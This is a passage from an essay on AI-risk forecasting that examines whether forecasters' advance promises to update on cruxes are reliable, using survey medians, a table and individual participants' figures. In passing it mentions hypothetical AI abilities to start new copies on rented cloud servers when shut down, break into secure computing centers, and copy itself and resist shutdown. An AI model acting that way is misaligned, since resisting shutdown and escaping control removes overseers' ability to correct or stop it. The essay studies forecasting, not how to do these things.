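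They would also have to agree in advance on what the third ability means. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post gave two readings. An AI might rent space from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone shuts one down, or it might break into secure private computing centers and run there, which is much harder. If evaluators announced that an AI had the ability based on the first reading, a skeptic who had meant the second could reasonably decline to update, but a skeptic who had never considered the difference could also use it as an excuse.

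### When it is reasonable to break a promise

The figures people give in advance may not be very reliable. The institute dropped 13 of the participants' answers because they were logically inconsistent. It also asked about AI's autonomous abilities twice, in almost the same words, first as a ten-minute question and then as a one-hour question.

| Concerned group's median | After about ten minutes | After about an hour |
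|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 40% | 25% |
| Catastrophe after a yes | 20% | 25% |
| Catastrophe after a no | 12% | 22.8% |

A no would lower the group's forecast from its original 25% by 13 points according to the first set of answers, and by about two points according to the second. Someone checking in 2031 could find that the group had kept or broken its promise, depending on which set they used.

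The participants never gave figures for a no, so the institute calculated them from their other answers, as in Alice's case. Yael's 19.4% depends on the 31.5% chance she gave to a yes. If she had said 20%, the same calculation would give 21%, and her promised cut would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.9. Participants should at least see these implied figures and agree to them before anyone uses them as a standard.

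The promised changes are also small compared with the ordinary movement of forecasts. The concerned group's median fell by five points in eight weeks, more than the change Yael promised if the answer is no after seven years. A better test would collect forecasts just before and just after the answer arrives, and average them over many people. If each person's forecast varies by about five points for unrelated reasons, the average of 11 people varies by about 1.5, which is just small enough to distinguish a promised cut of 3.5 points from no cut. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of news that reaches everyone at once, so a convincing test would also need several cruxes.

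Even a perfectly reliable promise to update may not suit the circumstances in which the event happens. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining the world in which the event would happen, including everything else likely to be true in it. Evaluators might find dangerous abilities in a world with strict laws on AI or in one with none, and Yael's 30.5% is an average over all such worlds. If the discovery comes when laws are strict, she has a good reason to stay below 30.5%. Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought that growth of more than 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

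New arguments can have the same effect. Someone might show in 2029 that an AI's ability to copy itself matters much less than people thought. A skeptic who had promised to raise his forecast if AIs gained that ability would then have a good reason to break his promise. But he may also find the argument convincing because he needs an excuse, as some of Tetlock's experts presumably did.

Forecasters can make such excuses harder to abuse by listing their exceptions in advance, as one skeptic in the project, called James, effectively did. He said that a yes would not worry him much, because the abilities might be only just present and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. If he gives these reasons in 2030, he won't be making them up to save his forecast. If someone raises an argument that nobody foresaw, people who don't know how the question was resolved could judge it. Over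 many questions, honest exceptions should sometimes lead a person to move further than promised and sometimes less far. If a skeptic's exceptions always keep his forecast low, or a concerned forecaster's always keep hers high, the charge of bias becomes much stronger.

A forecaster can also keep a promise that was biased from the start. Blake said that a yes would raise his forecast from 0.20% to 0.22%, so he could hardly fail to keep his word. A concerned forecaster who said that no result could reassure her would be just as unlikely to break hers. Blake thinks the discovery that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown should raise the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, while the median skeptic thinks it should multiply them by ten. Checking whether they keep their promises can't settle which increase is right, because that depends on facts about AI.
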